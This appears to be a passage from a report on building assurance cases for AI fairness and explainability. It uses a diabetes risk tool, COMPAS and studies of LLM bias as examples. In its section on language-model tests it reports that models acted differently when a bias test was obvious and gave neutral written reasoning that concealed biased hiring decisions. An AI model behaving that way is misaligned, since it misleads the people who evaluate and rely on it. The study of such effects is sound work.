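Hauer and colleagues use a hiring system as their running example, in which "fair enough" means fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. This is a poor substitute for fairness, because an employer could also reduce that risk by rejecting people who are unlikely to sue. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their process cannot supply a widely accepted definition of fairness and that different groups would reach different results. They leave the question of whether the process suits ethical testing to industrial trials.

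Hauer and colleagues' procedure gives a reviewer a threshold that a system can fail to meet, which the Turing pattern does not. But a test on decisions misses anyone the system never made a decision about, such as a blind applicant who gave up because the form did not work with a screen reader. A team could use the four arguments to decide what the case should cover, and Hauer and colleagues' procedure to fill in the argument about non-discrimination.

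### A tool for patients with type 2 diabetes

*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) organises a fairness case by the stages of a project. Its example is a tool under development at the University of York that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of hypertension (high blood pressure), for instance within the next six months. A clinician would consider the prediction and its explanation alongside the patient's records and what the patient says.

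The paper shows how to structure a fairness case for this tool but does not demonstrate that the tool is fair. Burr and colleagues, who use the same example, say that a full case is "not yet possible" because the research is still in progress.

Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the model in *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data*. They took records from Connected Bradford, a database covering a city in northern England, and kept those of people with type 2 diabetes. According to Kaas and colleagues, this left 476,000 patient records, of which the team used 42,000. From more than 14,000 variables, the team kept the 20 that clinics had recorded most often. It filled gaps in the data with averages, trained four models (naïve Bayes, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine) and used a fifth to combine their predictions.

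Kaas and colleagues provide a "fairness considerations map" to help teams find fairness issues. Burr and colleagues phrase it as a question for each of twelve stages. The table restates these questions as claims and compares them with what the published work on the tool offers.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence offered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project planning | A diverse team planned the tool | None | Who took part, and whether patients did |
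| Problem formulation | A risk prediction is a suitable solution | Hypertension is common in these patients and leads to other illnesses | No comparison with measuring blood pressure more often |
| Data extraction | The team verified where the data came from | A named database of real patients | Published counts differ; no account of who is absent |
| Data analysis | The team identified and reduced biases | A safety analysis listing possible biases | No breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity |
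| Preprocessing | Suitable people cleaned the data in a suitable way | A clinician advised on the variables | No justification for filling gaps with averages |
| Model selection and training | The model and its training suit the purpose | Other diabetes researchers often use these four methods | No comparison of their effects on different groups |
| Testing and validation | The team chose suitable measures | Accuracy and Cohen's kappa | Both are software defaults; no results by group |
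| Documentation | Those who need the information can understand it | Scores for the importance of each variable | No test with clinicians or patients |
| Implementation | The tool fits existing practice | A diagram of the intended workflow | No trial in a clinic |
| User training | Clinicians know their role and the tool's | None | What happens when they disagree with it |
| Use and monitoring | Someone is responsible for checking the tool | None | Who that is, and with what time |
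| Updating or withdrawal | The right people can act at set thresholds | None | No thresholds and nobody named |

Some of the blanks exist because the tool is not in use. Those in the early rows are more serious, because a team that kept no records of its planning cannot easily reconstruct them. The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) reports that regulators and policymakers advised on the TEA platform, but their advice is not evidence about who planned this tool.

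Many of the claims in the map also depend on the word "appropriate". For example, "appropriately diverse" team is as vague as "the tool is fair" without an explanation of which people the project needed and why. This vagueness is understandable because Kaas and colleagues present the map as a proof of concept and a prompt for further thought.

Burr and colleagues leave open whether to organise a case by attribute, as with the heart scans, or by stage. Organising by stage makes it hard to overlook a technical decision, such as how to fill gaps in the data. Organising by attribute is better for noticing people who never enter the data, such as those who rarely see a doctor. Either approach alone would probably miss something in this example.

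Problem formulation deserves more attention than it gets. Ozturk and colleagues labelled patients as high risk if their average blood pressure over seven days was above 140 systolic and 90 diastolic. People with readings that high usually already have hypertension, so the model may have learned to recognise people who have the condition instead of those who will develop it, as intended. *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) raises a related concern, that hypertension may cause some of the tool's main predictors. If both readings had to be above the limit, as the wording suggests, the label would also miss people with a high systolic reading alone, which is especially common in old age. The tool could then be unfair to older patients even if it reproduced the labels perfectly.

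A reviewer would also want to know whether the team counted patients, visits or records. Ozturk and colleagues report 476,000 patients with type 2 diabetes, about a third of the 1.4 million people in the database and several times the usual prevalence of the disease. The figure is probably a count of something else, perhaps records. They also describe a random subset of 43,000 patients, whereas Ryan Conmy and colleagues describe more than 42,000 rows, each representing a visit. People who attend often could dominate a dataset of visits. Ryan Conmy and colleagues recognise this danger and report deleting duplicate records, but a fairness case would still need a plain statement of how many people it covers.

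### What averages do to missing values

According to Ryan Conmy and colleagues, each variable was typically missing more than half of its values. Clinics recorded different things, and patients missed appointments. Ozturk and colleagues filled each gap with that variable's average across the dataset. Of these variables, the most important in the combined model was body mass index (BMI), a person's weight divided by the square of their height.

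Some invented numbers show how this can be unfair. Suppose that 90% of patients belong to a group with a mean BMI of 31 and 10% to a group with a mean of 27, and that clinics record BMI equally often in both. The overall average is

0.9 × 31 + 0.1 × 27 = 30.6

and every missing value becomes 30.6. For the larger group, this is on average 0.4 too low. For the smaller group, it is 3.6 too high, an error nine times as large. If half of all the values are missing, the completed data will show means of 30.8 and 28.8, so the difference between the groups shrinks from four points to two. The mean for the whole dataset stays at 30.6, and anyone who checks only that figure will see nothing wrong.

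If the model associates a higher BMI with greater risk, it will tend to overestimate the risk for people in the smaller group whose BMI is missing. Some of them may then take medication they do not need. Averages also hide differences within a group, because a very heavy patient and a very thin one are both assigned a BMI of 30.6.

Kaas and colleagues say that the team would have to justify its use of averages in the assurance case, but they do not offer a justification. Ryan Conmy and colleagues had already replaced averages with bag imputation, which uses machine learning to predict each missing value from other data. This should help if the other variables contain information about BMI, though the predictions may still be poor for a group with few records. The change also means that an assurance case has to specify which version of the tool it covers, since *Fair by design* describes the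 older method.

No method of filling gaps in patient data can recover the reason for a gap, which may be informative. For example, the clinical expert on Ryan Conmy and colleagues' project pointed out that a patient may have missed appointments because of another illness.

Their analysis also provides a partial list of fairness hazards. They adapted Hazop, a method from the chemical industry in which engineers use guidewords such as "no", "more" and "part of" to think of ways a process might go wrong. For the training data, they used "no" to consider whether an ethnic group with a higher genetic risk of hypertension was absent, and "more" to consider whether patients with a high BMI were over-represented, which would make predictions less accurate for everyone else. They suggest remedies such as having an expert review the database, showing clinicians similar past patients, and relying on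 the conversation with the patient. They concede that the database is too large to review easily by hand and that confidentiality limits what clinicians may see.

### Accuracy and kappa

The team measured performance in two ways. Accuracy is the proportion of patients whom the model classifies correctly. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

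A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve Bayes | 86.67% | 0.1296 |
| Neural network | 95.00% | −0.0034 |
| Random forest | 95.04% | 0.0000 |
| Support vector machine | 95.00% | −0.0008 |
| Combined model | 95.25% | 0.2183 |

Three of the models are about 95% accurate and have a kappa of about zero. This can happen when one class is much larger than the other. If 950 of 1,000 patients are at low risk, a model that labels everyone low risk is 95% accurate and misses all 50 patients at high risk.

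Ozturk and colleagues call the combined model's increase in kappa noteworthy, but 0.2183 is still low. They do not report the size of the classes, but it can be estimated from the published scores. If the random forest put every patient in the larger class, as its kappa of zero suggests, then about 496 of every 10,000 patients belong to the smaller class. To reach its published scores, the combined model would have to assign about 120 patients to that class and be right about roughly 70 of them, which is about one in seven of the patients it should have found. If the smaller class is the high-risk one, the model misses most of the patients it is meant to help.

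Neither measure shows which patients the errors affect. Burr and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that is right about 98 of 100 patients, but the two it gets wrong are the only two from their group. Without results for each group of patients, the team cannot support even the modest claim that the diabetes tool performs equally well for men and women. The team would also have to choose a fairness metric, and different metrics can give conflicting results.

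### Fairness to clinicians

Research on fairness in AI mostly concerns the people a system makes predictions about. Kaas and colleagues also consider the clinicians who would use the tool. If a hospital introduces it without consulting them, they will have to work out how to fit it into their work, and if the training is poor, they will have to teach themselves. The hospital may also expect them to notice when the tool's performance declines, but they may not have access to its overall results, and monitoring it could distract them from their patients. Kaas and colleagues do not think that giving clinicians this job is inherently unfair. The assurance case would have to explain why it is fair, perhaps because the hospital pays them for it or relieves them of other duties, and give evidence that they can do it reliably.

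Clinicians may also take the blame for the tool's errors. Kaas and colleagues ask whether a prediction should count as a second opinion from a junior colleague or a senior one, and what happens to a clinician who overrules the tool and turns out to be wrong. They fear that the clinician will become a "liability sink", a person who absorbs legal responsibility for the failures of a whole system (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*).

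The law in England and Wales makes this fear realistic. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argue that under negligence law there, courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by a software defect. They want reform that considers pooling the risk. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, says in a statement quoted by the legal commentary site Mondaq that clinicians may face allegations of negligence if they reject good advice from an AI system, and a claim for damages if they follow bad advice.

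How a hospital treats its clinicians also affects patients. A false alarm from the diabetes tool may lead to medication whose side effects are usually minor, such as dizziness, but occasionally severe. A missed case may end in a heart attack or stroke. Clinicians who expect blame for ignoring a warning have a reason to treat everyone the tool flags. If the tool overestimates risk for a minority because of how the team filled in missing values, that minority will receive more of the unnecessary treatment.

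A fairness case could therefore include a claim that the hospital does not discipline clinicians who record a clinical reason for overruling the tool. The evidence might be a written policy and the outcomes of past reviews. A claim about who pays damages would need different evidence, such as the contract terms on which the supplier agrees to cover them. Neither the policy nor the contract would change the law of negligence, so the hospital could not use them to claim that its clinicians face no additional legal risk.

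## What fairness measurements can and cannot show

The team behind the diabetes tool published no results by group. Suppose it had, and the tool missed 30% of high-risk patients among both men and women. This would support the claim that the tool misses high-risk men and women equally often, but it would not be enough to show that the tool treats them fairly. Statisticians compare groups in several other ways, and the same predictions can pass one comparison and fail another.

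### Three ways to compare groups

Most fairness metrics for yes-or-no predictions use four counts. A true positive (TP) is someone the system flags who has the condition it is looking for, such as an illness, a future crime or a talent for the job. A false positive (FP) is someone it flags by mistake, a false negative (FN) is someone with the condition whom it fails to flag, and a true negative (TN) is someone it correctly does not flag. The base rate, p, is the proportion of a group that has the condition.

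Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines these metrics for tools that sort people into high and low risk:

| Metric | What must be the same in both groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people flagged | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group |
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) | FPR = FP ÷ (FP + TN); FNR = FN ÷ (FN + TP) |
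| Equal predictive value | The positive predictive value (PPV), or share of flags that are right | PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP) |

People in different positions care about different rates. A healthy patient benefits from a low false positive rate, and a sick patient benefits from a low false negative rate. The clinician sees only the flag and wants to know how often flags are right, which is the predictive value.

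### Why the metrics conflict

In a group of N people, pN have the condition, and the system finds all of them except the share it misses:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

By the definition of PPV, the number of false positives for each true positive is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, so:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The remaining (1 − p)N people do not have the condition. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

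FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the term p/(1 − p) on the right can differ. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates, unless the system makes no false positives or finds no true positives.

Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%. The system has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

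| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Missed | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the condition | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| PPV | 350 ÷ 500 = 70% | 210 ÷ 300 = 70% |
| FNR | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |
| FPR | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 ≈ 13% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 30% |

The system is more than twice as likely to flag a healthy member of group A as a healthy member of group B. It also fails statistical parity.

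The developers can close the gap in false positive rates only by creating a gap in another measure. If they flag 120 more healthy people in group B, both groups would have a false positive rate of 30%, but only half of the people flagged in group B would have the condition. If they instead lower group A's rate to 13% while keeping its PPV at 70%, the system would miss 350 of the 500 people in group A who have the condition.

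*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. The first of its three fairness criteria, calibration, requires that in each group about 20% of the people with a score of 20% have the condition being predicted, and likewise for every other score. The other two require the groups to have the same average score among people who have the condition, and the same average score among people who do not. A system can meet all three criteria only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as well as to an algorithm.

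A more accurate system reduces the conflict. If the PPV in the example rose to 95%, the false positive rates would fall to about 3.7% for group A and 1.6% for group B. Group A's rate would still be more than twice group B's, but the difference would affect far fewer people.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) checked its scores against whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were right at about the same rate for white defendants (59%) and black defendants (63%). But among people who did not reoffend, it was nearly twice as likely to rate black defendants as high risk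 as it was white defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge. The company argued that COMPAS had equal predictive value, and other researchers found that it was calibrated. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers. ProPublica's 59% matches the predictive value that Chouldechova calculated for white defendants, so the journalists had already reported the near-equality that the company relied on.

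Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With rates this far apart, a tool with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

The arithmetic does not settle whether COMPAS was fair, but Chouldechova shows how to connect the error rates to their consequences. Suppose that a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for black defendants then exceeds the average for white defendants by

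(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

Under this policy, the gap in false positive rates means extra punishment for people who will not reoffend. If a high-risk rating led to help, such as a place on a support programme, the same gap would mean extra help. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

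*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Chouldechova used the same data, so her base rates are probably too high as well, but the conflict would disappear only if the corrected rates were equal across groups. A reviewer who finds such an error in a fairness case should check which claims depend on the base rate before rejecting the whole case.

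### Choosing a metric and defending the choice

Kaas and colleagues complain that Northpointe never made public its reasons for satisfying some measures of fairness and not others. A fairness case has to include these reasons, and the fairness pattern described earlier requires them. In the argument, the team should identify the harm each kind of error does, who suffers it, and which inequality the team is prepared to accept in return.

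For the hospital triage tool, a missed patient may die, while a false alarm may take a few minutes of a nurse's time. This is a good reason to claim equal false negative rates. The team would then accept that a larger share of alarms will be false in a group where serious illness is less common, and it should report the difference beside the claim. The argument would be weaker for the diabetes tool, where a false alarm can lead to unnecessary medication.

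Statistical parity needs a different justification. Chouldechova considers it suitable for employment or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but difficult to justify for predicting reoffending. It would be a poor choice for triage if patients from deprived districts are sicker on arrival, because the tool could reach parity only by overlooking some of them or by raising needless alarms about patients from other districts.

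Equal results across groups are not enough, whichever metric the team chooses. For example, two groups can have the same false negative rate because the tool misses 70% of patients in both. A fairness case should therefore combine a limit on the gap between groups with a minimum standard for each.

### How many people a comparison needs

The calculations so far treat the rates as exact, but a team can only estimate them from a sample. Suppose that a tool finds 80% of the people who have the condition in each of two groups. The team measured this true positive rate (1 − FNR) on 5,000 positives in the larger group and 50 in the smaller. The 95% margin of error for the gap between the groups is

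1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 5,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The measured gap is zero, but the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 11 points in either direction, so they do not support a claim that the gap is under 5 points. The 11-point margin is itself approximate. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of thumb that the approximation needs at least ten cases of each kind. The smaller group barely meets this threshold, with 40 patients found and 10 missed.

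More data on the larger group would barely help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 50. To bring the margin down to 5 points, the team needs n positives in the smaller group, where

1.96 × √(0.16 ÷ 5,000 + 0.16 ÷ n) = 0.05

This gives about 260 positives, which is enough only if the measured gap is zero. If the team measured a gap of 2 points, it would need a margin of 3 points to stay under 5, which would require about 790 positives.

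These counts include only positives, so a team has to test many more people to reach them. If 5% of a group has the condition, the team has to test about 5,200 members to find 260 positives. The diabetes project used about 42,000 records, of which perhaps 5% were in the smaller class. If that class is the high-risk one, a minority with 2% of the records would have about 42 positives, and the team would have to use some of them for training.

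Teams sometimes report "no statistically significant difference". With 50 positives in the smaller group, this is weak evidence of equality, because the test would usually miss a true gap of 10 points. The team could pool data from several hospitals or make a more modest claim, such as that the gap is under 12 points. It could also admit that it does not know how well the tool works for the smaller group, so that the hospital knows where to collect more data.

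### Errors in the records

To compare groups, the team must know which group each person belongs to. Some patients decline to state their ethnicity, and many organisations never ask. If the team leaves these people out, its claim covers only those with a recorded group. If it guesses their group from names or addresses, wrong guesses can hide a real gap between groups.

Suppose that 900 positives belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and that the tool finds 80% of the majority positives and 60% of the minority positives. The team guesses which group each person belongs to, and is right for 90% of each group. It will label 180 people as minority members, of whom 90 belong to the minority and 90 to the majority. The tool finds 54 of these minority members and 72 of these majority members, or 70% of the 180. The rate for the people labelled as the majority is just under 80%, so a true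 gap of 20 points looks like a gap of about 10. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's errors. If they are related, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

The recorded outcomes may be wrong too. COMPAS predicts reoffending, but researchers can observe only the reoffenders whom the police catch. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police are better at catching offenders from one group, every metric that uses recorded outcomes may be misleading.

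The triage tool could have the same problem. Suppose 100 patients from poor districts deteriorate, but staff notice and record only 60 of them. The tool flags 48 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. According to the hospital's records, it finds 80% of deteriorating patients from poor districts, which may be the same as for everyone else. It actually finds 56%, and the 8 unrecorded patients it correctly flagged count as false alarms.

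More data of the same kind would not reveal this error. The team needs evidence about outcomes that does not depend on what the same staff notice. For example, clinicians from another hospital could review a random sample of full patient histories, or the team could compare deaths. An assurance case that reports only the 80% should state the assumption that staff record deterioration equally well in all groups, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

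### Intersecting groups

Equal results for men and women, and for two ethnic groups, do not guarantee equal results for the women in each ethnic group. In this invented example, each cell represents 100 positives:

| True positive rate | Ethnic group 1 | Ethnic group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Men | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A team that compared only the totals would find perfect equality.

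In hiring, average results can hide differences between subgroups. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tests how a language model matches freelancers to projects, using synthetic data built from real profiles on a European marketplace. It finds minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but the model weights signals of productivity differently for different demographic subgroups. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which several models gave higher scores to female names and lower scores to the names of black men with comparable qualifications. A comparison by race alone could miss this difference because it would group black women with black men.

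Checking the intersections makes the shortage of data worse. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands give 30 subgroups, which would need about 7,800 positives if each required 260. With this many comparisons, some gaps will also look significant by chance. The team could choose the subgroups in advance, with help from the people affected, and treat any other gap it finds as a reason for a new test.

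### Gaming a metric, and changes after launch

A team that has to meet a target may do so in ways that help nobody. Kaas and colleagues describe a hiring system hard-coded to select one woman for every man. If equal numbers of men and women apply, this rule guarantees statistical parity. But the employer could choose the men carefully and the women almost at random. If the women then did badly, their results would seem to confirm the original prejudice.

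A developer can game equal error rates by making the system worse for the better-served group until the rates match. A developer can also try many metrics, thresholds and group definitions, and report the combination with the smallest gap. A reviewer can guard against this selective reporting by asking for a record of these choices dated before the test, and for results on the metrics the developer did not choose.

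Even an accurate result goes out of date. In the example with two groups, if the base rate in group B falls from 30% to 20% while both error rates stay the same, the predictive value falls from 70% to about 58%, even though the system has not changed. The tool can also change the outcomes it predicts. If nurses respond to an alarm and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the records will show a false alarm. A group that receives prompt care may then seem to have a higher false positive rate than a group whose alarms the nurses ignore.

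Regular monitoring has the same sampling problem at every check. If a group has 260 positives a year, a quarterly check has about 65, and the margin of error is again about 10 points. The hospital could run quarterly checks to look for sudden failures and use a full year of data for any claim about a small gap.

### Fairness tests of language models

Developers of language models often report results on standard bias tests. One of the most popular, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), consists of multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether a boy or a girl is better at maths, with very little information about either. An employer that builds a screening tool on a purchased model might cite the supplier's BBQ score in its fairness case, but the score may not distinguish one model from another. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025)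 notes that almost all models of the Llama 2 generation, from 2023, already scored above 90%.

There is also little reason to think such scores predict behaviour in real use. Lum and colleagues compared short, artificial tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users, and exercises for English learners. For the seven models they tested, using the artificial tests to choose the least biased model worked no better than choosing at random. Results from the realistic tasks did not agree with one another either, so replacing BBQ with a single better benchmark would probably not solve the problem. The models were small or old, but newer studies suggest the same.

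In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of black over white candidates and women over men. The models justified their decisions in neutral terms, so their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. A model could therefore pass a test with simple prompts and still discriminate when an employer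 adds details of its own.

Other studies of hiring have found bias in the opposite direction, sometimes in the same models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggests that test design explains much of this disagreement. Lukk wrote 600 requests for financial help, with names that suggested the claimant's race and gender, and gave them to 14 models. When the models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favoured black, Hispanic and Asian claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants slightly below white ones.

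Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests were identical except for the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. In a disguised version, where the people's circumstances also differed, it split the money equally in only 2% of the comparisons by race. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of this rise may be noise, because Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences do not cancel out. But the equal splits suggest that the models respond differently when the test is obvious. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, likewise found that making a test's purpose clearer in the prompt changed the gender bias measured.

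Many of these tests rely on names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four signals of a user's race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions. An audit based on one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases. The majority is not necessarily right, but an audit's findings can depend heavily on which signal the auditor chooses. When given names typical of black Americans and asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in at most 36% of cases. A test that swaps names may therefore find no gap because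 the model did not infer race from the names.

Evaluators also tend to test a model through its programming interface (API), while most people use a chatbot on a website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots and to the closest matching models through the API. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 points lower on the websites. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the 1.3-point lead through the API amounts to fewer than three of the 200 questions. The lower average on the websites is more convincing, although most of the benchmarks measured ability instead of bias, and the researchers could not confirm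 that each website ran the same model as the API.

None of these studies observed real employers, patients or claimants. They show that measured bias changes with the prompt, the signal and the route of access, so an employer can learn little about its own screening tool from a supplier's score. The employer needs to test the finished tool with its own instructions and realistic applications. It should also vary the order of candidates, because *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit in which order effects and ties were as large as the demographic effects under study.

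### Claims that each measurement can support

| Measurement | A claim it can support | What the claim still needs, or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each group flagged or selected | The system selects the groups at similar rates | Evidence that it selects the right people, and a reason to want equal rates |
| False negative rate by group, with a margin of error | Among people with a recorded condition, the gap in missed cases is below a stated limit | Evidence that staff record the condition equally well in each group |
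| False positive rate by group, with a margin of error | The system wrongly flags people at similar rates | An account of what happens to the people it flags |
| Predictive value by group | A flag is about equally reliable for each group | Error rates, which will usually differ if base rates do |
| Results for intersecting groups | The limit on the gap holds for each subgroup with enough data | Subgroups that are too small to measure |
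| Results with inferred group labels | There is a gap between the groups as labelled | The accuracy of the labels, before any claim that a gap is small |
| Test that swaps names on the same documents | Changing these names changes the result by less than a stated amount | Other signals of identity, such as dialect or a college |
| Ready-made benchmark, such as BBQ | This version of the model had this score under these test conditions | Any particular application of the model |
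| Test of the finished application on realistic inputs | This version treats the groups similarly on inputs like these | Inputs and users that the test did not anticipate |
| Monitoring after launch | The gap stayed below the limit during a stated period | Later periods, and people who never reach the system |

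## How the case for explainability is built and what supports it

Part of the fuller claim for the hospital triage tool was that the nurse can see the reasons for each score and overrule it. To support this, the hospital needs evidence that the reasons on the screen are the ones that produced the score, that nurses understand them, and that a nurse who disagrees has the authority and time to overrule the score. Error rates cannot provide this evidence.

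### What counts as an explanation

The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Explainability is the ability to give people an accurate and usable account of a system and its decisions, and it also depends on who is asking. A statistician can easily interpret a score that adds up ten weighted measurements, but a patient who hears only that she scored 6 has no explanation. Statistical tools help a good deal with interpretability but much less with explaining a decision to a varied public.

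Other writers use the words differently. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, use "interpretable" as the general term. They call a model transparent if people can understand how it really works, for example if they could work out its outputs from its inputs in a reasonable time. They call it explainable if someone can account for its decisions afterwards by analysis or approximation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) applies "interpretability" to a model's overall logic and "explainability" to the reasons for a single prediction. A supplier who calls a product "explainable" may therefore mean only that the software draws a chart beside each output, so an assurance case should define the word at first use.

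The ICO and the Institute also distinguish explanations of process from explanations of outcome in their joint 2020 guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. An explanation of process shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. An explanation of outcome gives the reasons for one decision in everyday language. A journalist asking whether the hospital should have bought the triage tool needs the process explained, while a patient asking why she waited three hours needs the outcome explained.

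In its annexe on assurance cases, the ICO presents them as a way to organise explanations of process. It lists fairness, responsibility, safety and beneficial impact among the goals of such cases, so a hospital's fairness case could be part of its explanation to patients. The ICO suggests a short summary for the people affected by decisions, a longer version for auditors, and restricted access to evidence that is private or commercially sensitive. A supplier could give its case to the hospital, which could pass the relevant parts to patients. None of this would help the patient who waited three hours, because the case is about the system, not her visit.

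### The Turing pattern

The Institute's explainability and fairness patterns come from the same project on digital mental health technologies, and both have a place for stakeholders beside the goal claim. The explainability pattern divides the argument into process and outcome, and then into four more specific arguments.

The argument about transparency and accountability covers who was responsible for what, and why the team included or left out certain data. It also requires a statement of funding and conflicts of interest. People who had used these technologies asked for such a statement in the project's workshops. Their request was reasonable, because users might judge a therapy app's advice differently if they knew that a drug company had funded the app.

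The argument for responsible project governance is the largest and has three parts. The team shows that stakeholders helped to formulate the problem and decide how to use the data. It sets out what people need to know about the model, including any accuracy the team gave up to make the model easier to interpret. The team also shows that it can communicate the result accessibly, which is difficult when the result is a probability, and more so when the user has only a few seconds to read it.

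Under informed and autonomous decision-making, the team argues that its explanations give enough detail without overwhelming the user, and that people can challenge an outcome as well as hear the reasons for it. The fourth argument, on sustainable impact, concerns what happens when people receive explanations repeatedly. The Institute compares this to an excuse for being late, which becomes less convincing if the person keeps arriving late and giving the same excuse. A chatbot that keeps giving the same irrelevant explanation will also lose its users' trust, so a test on launch day cannot support this argument.

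The Institute deliberately does not prescribe any evidence. It thinks that the right evidence depends too much on the model, the users and the setting, and that developers and regulators should be free to choose it as standards develop. It offers three questions: whether each item is relevant to the claim above it, whether the items together are sufficient, and whether the whole case justifies the goal. The second is the hardest to satisfy. For example, a manual describing how the software calculates its explanations is relevant to the claim that patients can understand them, but far from sufficient.

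The pattern makes explainability a goal in its own right. In Porter and colleagues' PRAISE pattern, by contrast, transparency mainly supports the other principles.

### Who needs to understand what

Ward and Habli's pattern is narrower. They ask who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand, when, and in what form. Their goal claim has blanks for the model, the type of interpretability and the context, and it rests on three claims:

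- **Right method:** the explanation is of the required type and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the right people receive it at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

The choice of explanation method depends partly on why the explanation is needed. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, contrasts a project that must be able to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one where no accident is permissible and engineers need to predict the model's behaviour. The choice also depends on the audience. Developers usually need a view of the whole model, whereas a clinician needs the reasons for a single prediction, shown beside it. Investigators of a driverless car may need an explanation only after an incident. Aviation regulators set separate explainability objectives for different audiences.

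Ward and Habli fill in the pattern for a DeepMind system that helps diagnose retinal disease. One neural network turns a scan of the eye into a map of tissue types, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and check the map against the scan. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition, because the system's structure is the explanation.

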